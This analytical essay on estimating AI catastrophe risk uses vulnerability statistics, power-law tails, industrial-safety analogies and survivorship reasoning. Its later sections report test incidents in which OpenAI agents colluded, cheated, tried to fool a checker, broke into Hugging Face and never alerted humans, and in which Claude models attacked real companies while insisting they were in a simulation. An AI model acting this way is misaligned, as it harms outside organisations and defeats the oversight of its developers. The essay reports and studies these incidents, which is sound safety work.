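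The group has a stronger objection to the idea that the defences used against criminals will also work against a rogue system. A good password stops most thieves but not a foreign intelligence service, so spy agencies also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. If defenders use AI systems to guard against other AI systems, the guards have to be trustworthy, because two misaligned systems might collude. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan therefore depends on alignment at least partly succeeding, even though they treat alignment as a minor defence.

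They also expect organisations to test AI thoroughly before trusting it with anything important. The AI Futures Project offers the chatbot Grok as a counterexample. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025, but it was soon back online and millions of people still asked it for facts. The least careful organisation may therefore matter more than the typical one.

### The November 2026 restatement

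Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation, STABL. They sort opinions by whether people accept two claims: that AI could transform society, and that slow-changing institutions will limit its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, accept only the first. People who want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption tend to accept only the second. Kapoor and colleagues accept both claims.

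They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore think restricting or aligning the models will not be enough, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

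The position seems to have become more cautious about self-improving AI. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended that reasoning "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That brings him closer to the AI Futures Project, which expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides.

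The case for resilience against misuse doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. In their essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers don't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to adopt anything. The important question is whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, which is partly measurable in cybersecurity.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Researchers and software makers use a shared catalogue to publish the security flaws they find, so that users know what to fix. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that 48,150 were published in all of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers had used about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before.

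The number of exploited flaws rose from 1.8 a day to 4.3, even though their share of all flaws was stable. The earlier rate comes from 1.4% of 48,150 flaws, or about 670, while VulnCheck had already counted 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026 with seven weeks to go. A hospital has to deal with every exploited flaw in its software, and the thousands of harmless ones that researchers found at the same time don't reduce that work.

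Other counts show a smaller rise. The security group Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Microsoft's October update fixed 1,415 flaws, and attackers had used only one of them by then. But the government adds a flaw to its list only once it has evidence of an attack, so the 2026 figure may still grow. The list also doesn't show how many victims each flaw had, and attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations.

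Google's figures give some idea of whether attackers or defenders find flaws first. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploited flaws rose 71%, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, rose only from 8 to 11 a month. The larger figures probably include zero-days. If so, other exploited flaws rose from 2.5 to 7 a month, and most of the growth came from flaws that defenders already knew about but had not fixed everywhere.

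Defenders also have less time. For the flaws attackers used, VulnCheck found that the median time between publication and the first attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An organisation that took 100 days to install updates would have been ahead of the typical first attack in 2025, but not in the first half of 2026.

Finding software flaws has become much easier than repairing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% were marked as fixed, though some of the reports may have been too recent to act on. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, now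 handle minor reports in public so that more people can help.

Cisco Talos expects the surge in newly found software flaws to subside, because AI models are mostly finding familiar kinds of mistakes in a limited stock of decades-old code. Reports of one kind of flaw discovered in 2000 rose until 2005 and then declined. Developers can also use AI to check new programs before release. If Talos is right, software may end up safer than it was before AI, but organisations that are slow to update will be in danger until then. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids most at risk.

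### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Talos's forecast is about familiar mistakes in individual programs, whereas a discovery announced in December 2026 concerned the mathematics that many programs share. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are keeping the methods and the names of the algorithms secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

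This was in many ways a success for defence. The people who found the weaknesses wanted to fix them, AI helped, and replacements already existed. But many banks, phones and government offices use the same few algorithms, so one discovery could expose a huge number of systems at once. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in relying on a few AI models. A weak algorithm is also harder to repair than an ordinary flaw, because everyone who uses it has to replace it. Even then, encrypted messages that a spy has already copied are still protected only by the old algorithm.

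The defenders were probably first because two companies had stronger models than anyone else and had not released them. Restricting access therefore helped, though perhaps only briefly. If freely available models are only months behind, other people may be able to find the same weaknesses in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch to the newer standards by the middle of that year, but a hospital with old equipment may take much longer.

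### Why biology is harder

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Since an attacker needs more than information, governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support, since few of the beginners completed the core laboratory tasks even with AI's help.

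All of these defences have to work before an attacker releases anything, because vaccines can't be rolled out like software updates once a disease is spreading. A company can patch millions of computers in a day at almost no cost and withdraw the patch if something goes wrong, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, and then factories have to make billions of doses and nurses have to inject them. Covid vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but the first vaccinations outside trials still came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. An infection that doubled every week without slowing would go from one person to 8 billion in 33 weeks. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but a vaccine made in record time could still come too late for most people.

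Defenders against biological misuse also can't inspect and repair their own systems the way programmers can. When AI finds a flaw in a program, the programmer can rewrite the code. But if AI found a new way for a virus to escape the immune system, doctors couldn't rewrite the immune system, and a treatment might take years.

Cyber defenders have learned from thousands of real attacks. Nobody has had that kind of practice against an engineered pandemic, though natural outbreaks provide some. Good results in cybersecurity are therefore only weak evidence about biology. Measures such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of good masks would be the closest equivalent to hardening a computer network, because they work against diseases nobody has seen yet. They fit the case for resilience well, but governments would have to pay for them before any attack had shown they were needed.

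The case for keeping safeguards on the models themselves is also stronger in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals can obstruct casual attackers, which may not matter much when a determined criminal can switch to another model. But if Amodei is right, the people to worry about in biology are those who want to kill but lack the skill, and stopping even some of them could prevent an attack with irreversible consequences.

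## Whether small events can predict very large ones

Nobody has seen an AI-enabled catastrophe, so nobody can estimate how often they happen by counting past cases. Insurers have a similar problem with the worst floods and earthquakes, and they often estimate the frequency of these by extrapolating from smaller ones, which are common enough to count. This works if the largest events follow the same pattern as the rest and the pattern stays the same over time. AI misuse may meet neither condition.

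### Power laws

Some earthquakes, wars and cities are thousands of times larger than others. Their sizes often follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes them rarer by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 5, and 1,000 events in a century cost more than $1 million each. About 200 of them will exceed $10 million, 40 will exceed $100 million and 8 will exceed $1 billion. Someone who had recorded only the smaller events could still estimate how often a billion-dollar one would happen.

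In symbols, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the more common very large events are. Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) lists exponents of about 0.4 for the intensity of wars and 0.7 for the number of victims in large cases of identity theft.

Scientists often take a power law as a sign that large and small events have the same cause. On this interpretation, a great earthquake starts as an ordinary one and happens to keep growing. If AI misuse followed a power law for the same reason, that would support the view that a catastrophe would be a larger version of present misuse.

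### A study of cyber losses

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losses from computer failures and attacks follow a power law. It used insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 to identify over 150 smaller events that each hit at least two organisations, and four catastrophes that each cost about $1 billion or more. Three of the four were attacks, including the theft of data through MOVEit, a program companies use to transfer files. The fourth was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, so the record mixes misuse with accidents.

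Insurance claims don't show the full cost of an event, because policies have deductibles and upper limits. The researchers therefore measured size by the number of organisations that made a claim, adjusted for the number of claims in their data from each year. They found that an event ten times larger is 5 to 7 times less likely. They then extended the pattern to events larger than MOVEit, the largest in their data.

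| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between events of at least this size | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

If an event like MOVEit costs $2 billion, which is a deliberately high figure, one 100 times as large would cost $200 billion.

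The 5-to-7-fold fall is in the chance of an event exceeding a given size. The probability density (roughly, the chance of an event close to a given size) falls faster. In the best fit, its exponent is 1.74, so it falls about 55-fold for each tenfold increase in size. The exponent for exceeding a size is always smaller by 1, so here it is 0.74, which gives a fall of 10^0.74, or about 5.5-fold. One equation in the paper has 1.74 where it should have 0.74, but the result of 5.5 is correct.

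The tail exponent is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the number falls. A factor of 5 gives an exponent of about 0.70 and a factor of 7 gives about 0.85, so the exponent is between those values. This is close to the 0.7 that Sornette gives for identity theft, using different data that ended in 2007.

### Averages that never settle

When the exponent is below 1, larger events do more damage in total than smaller ones, even though they are rarer. If events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, they do about 1.8 times as much total damage, and the same ratio applies to each further tenfold increase in size. Most of the damage therefore comes from the few largest events, which a short record will probably miss.

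With an exponent of 0.74, the average loss tends to keep growing as more events are recorded, whereas with an exponent above 1 it would eventually settle. Someone who recorded ten times as many events would typically find that the largest loss was about 22 times as large as before and that the average had more than doubled. Another tenfold increase would typically more than double the average again. An insurer who based premiums on the average past loss would therefore usually charge too little, even with honest and complete records.

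Losses have an upper limit, because there is only so much to destroy, so the average loss is finite. But that average depends on where the power law stops, and we can't tell where that is from the events recorded so far.

### Doubts about the fit

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a power law could plausibly have produced their data, and the power law passed comfortably. They also tried two other curves on which enormous events are rarer. Both fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. If one of the other curves is right, an event 100 times the size of MOVEit could be much rarer than once in 206 years.

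The 206-year figure is an average of very different estimates. The researchers drew 10,000 random samples from their events and fitted a new power law to each. The standard deviation of the results was three times their average. Since a waiting time can't be negative, some samples must have given extremely long waits, which pulled the average up. Most of the samples probably gave waits shorter than 206 years.

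Averaging the waiting times also makes the danger look smaller than averaging the yearly probabilities. Suppose estimates of 50 and 1,000 years are equally plausible. The average wait is 525 years, which implies a risk of about 0.2% a year. But the two yearly risks are 2% and 0.1%, which average just over 1%. Someone deciding whether to pay for protection this year should use the average yearly risk.

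The estimate predicts far fewer large events than the historical record shows. If events ten times as large as MOVEit happen once in 28 years, there should have been about one between 1998 and 2026. Using a loss of $1 billion for MOVEit, Henderson and colleagues count nine. At a constant rate of one per 28 years, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. The researchers reply that most of the historical losses came before 2005, and that only one event since then was ten times as costly as the CrowdStrike failure. They add that the number of victims is a rough guide to cost. CrowdStrike's update caused the largest loss of the four catastrophes, about $1.7 billion, but ranked third by number of victims. These are fair points, but the first implies that the rate has changed over time.

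Even a perfect fit would tell us little about existential risk. Five natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $100 billion, and the world absorbed the losses. If we extend the same line to a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, we would expect one about every 13,000 years. This is little reassurance, because the loss would be 50,000 times as large as any in the data, and insurance claims might not be a suitable measure of an attack that killed billions of people.

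### Dragon-kings

Sornette argues that the largest events are sometimes larger than the pattern of smaller events would suggest, because a different mechanism produces them. He calls these events dragon-kings. His argument is a statistical version of the claim that existential risk differs in kind from present-day misuse. But Sornette thinks dragon-kings are partly predictable, because the mechanism behind them often produces warning signs.

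In one of his examples, researchers put a composite material under constant stress. The material makes tiny cracking sounds as it weakens, and the energy of the sounds follows a power law. Then the whole piece breaks, releasing many times more energy than any earlier crack. The stress stays the same throughout, but near the end the cracks start to make each other grow. Someone who looked only at the sizes of the small cracks would have badly underestimated the final one.

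Falls in the stock market show how events that seem independent can combine. According to Sornette, the Nasdaq, an American stock index, fell 10% in a single day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in 1,000. If each day were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. But crashes of that size have happened many times, because frightened investors sell when they see others selling.

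AI could link separate attacks in a similar way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, notes that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a flaw in a shared model could affect everyone who uses it, and the record of single break-ins would give little idea of the damage.

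Researchers disagree about how to recognise a dragon-king. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, re-examined falls in the Nasdaq between 1971 and 2000. They fitted a curve to all the falls, as earlier researchers had done, and nearly all of the largest tenth were larger than it predicted. But when they fitted the same type of curve to only the large falls, even the most extreme ones were unexceptional. They concluded that whether an event counts as a dragon-king depends on the model it is compared with.

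They found the same with insured losses from American catastrophes. The three costliest between 1990 and 2004 were Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the terrorist attack on the World Trade Center. Two of them look like outliers if one fits a curve to every loss, but none does if one fits a power law to only the large losses. This also weakens the idea that events that fit the same power law must have the same cause, since these three had different causes and need different defences. So an AI catastrophe could fit the pattern of earlier misuse and still have a different cause.

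Sornette accepts that there is no single way to identify dragon-kings. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) offers two formal tests that can detect even a single dragon-king in a sample. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, welcome such progress but still call the field "very delicate and difficult". The tests also work only after the extreme event has happened, so they could help classify an AI catastrophe but not predict one. Prediction requires looking for a mechanism, such as shared models, that could make many small failures happen together.

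### Losses that begin at a threshold

If harm begins only once a system crosses some threshold, there may be no small harms to count. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a simple mathematical model of this. A quantity such as computing power, or how independently a system acts, varies at random. The loss is zero unless that quantity exceeds a critical value, in which case the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be enormous. The chance of an enormous loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

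Suppose the quantity varies from year to year in a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above its average. The chance of crossing it in a given year is about 0.1%. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the chance becomes about 2%, and after another such rise it is about 16%. The recorded loss would still be zero in most years, so a government that tracked only losses would usually see no change, even though the chance of crossing had grown more than a hundredfold. To detect the increase, it would have to measure how close systems were to the threshold.

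Perrier presents no data and does not specify the critical quantity. The result also depends on losses being enormous as soon as a system crosses the threshold. In the paper's example, the system's state changes with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a system that had just crossed would have changed only a little, and people would probably see some small harms first. The model shows that a clean record is compatible with great danger, but it does not show that AI has such a threshold.

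### Minor injuries and major disasters

Industrial safety has a longer history of using small events to predict large ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers drew this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the bottom would also prevent the major ones at the top.

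Preventing minor accidents can also prevent serious ones when the same hazard causes both. A worker who slips on an oily floor may get a bruise or a broken skull, so cleaning the floor prevents both. But a company can reduce slips without making its pressure vessels any less likely to explode. Safety researchers have also complained that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, since his original records have not survived. His "major" injuries were mostly serious injuries to one person, not disasters that killed dozens.

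The best-known example of the mistake is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting part of the plant overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. In 2007 an independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its American refineries were controlling the risk of such accidents.

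Some small events at Texas City did give warning. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. In most of them, flammable vapour escaped near the ground but didn't catch fire. Hardly anyone was hurt, so these incidents barely affected the injury statistics. They were still much better evidence of the coming explosion than hundreds of minor injuries were, because they involved the same equipment and the same danger.

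The same distinction applies to AI misuse. If the danger were a plague, a thousand romance scams would be like the sprained ankles, because they use none of the equipment or biological skill that a plague requires. An attempt to order dangerous DNA that a supplier caught by luck would be like the leaks. But if the danger were the accumulation of harm that Kasirzadeh describes, the scams would be part of it.

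After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on each other, several trivial faults will eventually coincide and cause a disaster. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They add that AI is much easier to obtain than a reactor, so things can go wrong in far more places. They did not expect fatal risks soon, partly because AI systems at the time could not take on tasks they weren't designed for, but agents now can.

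Perrow's argument is a reason to count faults instead of harms. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one day in 50, and a disaster happens only when all three fail on the same day. That will happen about once every 342 years, so the company could easily go a century without a disaster. But if 1,000 companies have the same arrangement, one of them will have a disaster about every four months. Each company could estimate its risk within a year by counting how often each safeguard failed, which it could not do from its own record of disasters. This calculation underestimates the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together.

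### What an absence of catastrophe proves

AI has been in wide use for about four years, since late 2022, without a catastrophe. Some people find this reassuring, but it rules out only very high rates of catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is *e*^(−4*r*), where *e* is about 2.718. A common statistical standard is to rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%, which here means rates above 0.75 a year. At a rate of 0.75, the chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year would be slightly better than even.

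| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

The upper bound on the yearly rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of years without a catastrophe. Showing in this way that the rate is below 1% a year would take about 300 such years. Counting years before 2022 wouldn't help, because nobody had these systems then. The record without nuclear war since 1945 is much longer, but the same limit applies.

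The figure of 0.75 is an upper bound, and the actual rate may be far lower. The likelihood ratio better shows how much the quiet years should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% a year and that it is practically zero. The chance of four quiet years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, in the first case and 100% in the second. Their credence in the 10% risk should therefore fall from 50% to about 40%. Someone who had expected a catastrophe almost every year should change their mind much more. Someone who thinks the danger will begin only with more capable systems also expected four quiet years, so they have no reason to change their mind.

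*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes that one group should write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have not happened, and that insurance underwriters should separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In one exercise, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The proposed method makes people think about dangers that are missing from the record, and a detailed story can also reveal that a frightening idea is implausible. But the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

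### Only survivors can look back

Extinction creates a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that, because of this selection effect, people who estimate such risks from the Earth's history will tend to underestimate them. They were mainly considering asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions.

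Imagine 100 planets like ours. A certain kind of disaster strikes 50 of them and kills everyone on 45 of those. Observers remain on 55 planets, only 5 of which were struck. If the observers pooled their records, they would find that about 9% of their planets had been struck, although the true figure for all 100 was 50%. The deadlier the disaster, the more the survivors' records understate the risk. If it always killed everyone, no surviving planet would have been struck, whether the risk had been 1% or 90%.

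Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects the claim that the effect biases estimates of risk. One way to see the disagreement is to ask whether our survival counts as evidence. If we take for granted that somebody is here to ask the question, a clean record was certain whatever the risk, so its likelihood ratio is 1. But if we treat our survival as something that might not have happened, it is less probable in a dangerous world and is therefore some evidence of safety.

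Over four years, the dispute makes little difference. If someone starts out undecided between a 10% yearly risk of extinction and no risk, surviving those years either leaves their credence in the 10% risk at 50% or lowers it to 40%. The dispute would matter much more if someone tried to infer safety from thousands of years of human history. It matters less for catastrophes with many survivors, because people would be left to observe them. If no AI disaster had killed a million people, that would be evidence about disasters of that size, but only for the kinds of systems that existed at the time.

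### Attackers who keep changing

All of these calculations assume stationarity, meaning that the process producing the events stays the same. This assumption roughly holds for earthquakes over a few centuries, because the Earth's crust changes slowly, but AI systems change too quickly for it to hold.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task a system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. It measures difficulty, not how long a system can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months,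 which is about a tenfold increase each year.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, puts the growth of time horizons before 2024 at a slower rate, about threefold a year. Henderson and colleagues' data end in 2024. In the two years since then, time horizons would have grown about elevenfold at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months, and a hundredfold at the newest rate. The attackers behind the claims from 2020 to 2024 therefore had much weaker tools, and many had no AI at all.

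The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly well established for tasks like METR's. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than these tasks. He compares horizons estimated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly than the trend implied.

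A cyberattack resembles METR's tasks in one way, since it is usually clear whether a break-in has worked. But a real company's network is unpredictable, and its staff may notice the intruder. Attackers' abilities have probably grown more slowly than performance on the benchmark, though fast enough to make a five-year-old record misleading.

Longer time horizons need not make losses ten times as large, because defenders have AI too. But if attacks merely became twice as common, without becoming larger, the estimated wait for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would fall from 206 years to 103. If every event became ten times as large, the wait would fall to about 28 years, the original estimate for an event 10 times the size of MOVEit. The wait could also grow, if defenders repaired flaws faster than attackers could find them. Losses before 2005 were unusually large, and a forecast of the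 following 20 years based on them would have been too gloomy.

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious. Their examples run from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. They expect insurers' statistical models to lag behind, because those models need years of stable data. Insurers could reduce the lag by using only recent data, but they would then have too few events to estimate a tail exponent with any confidence. Henderson and colleagues found over 150 smaller events and four catastrophes in five years, so one year's data would contain about 30 smaller events and, on average, less than one catastrophe. By the time insurers had collected more data, the attackers would have changed again.

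## Attacks that no human ordered

People started every attack in the companies' misuse reports, but in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had, during tests, broken into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far about loss of control, and they help show which lessons from human misuse also apply to it.

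### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, also investigated it and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

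The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the outside world, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. But 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

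OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, mostly about how to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automatic checker to read their records and disqualify cheats, so they began looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the checker worked. OpenAI's scoring didn't include such a check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

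The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's network, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced the affected passwords and keys, brought in outside investigators and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

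Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after an alarm about other activity on its network.

OpenAI had already missed several warnings. On 27 June, staff investigating an alarm found that the agents were communicating without authorisation, but decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents sent so many messages that an internal service crashed, and investigators found that an agent had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Like the vapour leaks at Texas City, these events did little harm but involved the same equipment and the same danger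 as the later disaster.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. It doesn't meet the strict one that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing. But for almost two weeks the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions without the company knowing.

### What the agents wrote

Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

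The agents had some limits. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another objected to a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked system, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. The agents also tried much harder to deceive the checker than to deceive people, and were open about it in their reasoning. The incident therefore shows that capable agents can behave very badly, but it isn't evidence that they can hide bad intentions for years.

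The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents, but none of these was rare on its own. Nor was the behaviour confined to hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent asked to complete a spreadsheet couldn't reach the files it needed and tried to break through the restrictions. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common as training went on. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says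 AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, and that researchers had found at least ten other websites that OpenAI's agents used similarly.

In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its commercial models made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. But a swarm needs only one agent to find a way out that the others can follow. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, at least one agent is almost certain to succeed. If each agent's chance were 100 times lower, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 18%. In July, a single agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds were using it.

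### The incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and reported a fourth incident, but found no others as serious. In each case, the company had told Claude to retrieve secret information from a fictional target in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup let the model reach the real internet.

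| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
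| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attack. The company attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation. Researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was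 unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm.

The first three incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This low rate mostly reflects how rarely the models ended up in such a situation. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are probably safer, though before doing harm they always said they were in a simulation, which was true in this case.

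Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their task, coordinated with each other or tried to avoid oversight. Faulty sandboxes caused only some such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

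### When bad behaviour spreads

OpenAI's training had rewarded some forms of cheating, so it matters whether a model that learns to misbehave in one setting also misbehaves in others. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that it can, and called the effect emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none. For example, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans.

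The change disappeared when the researchers altered the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone didn't cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

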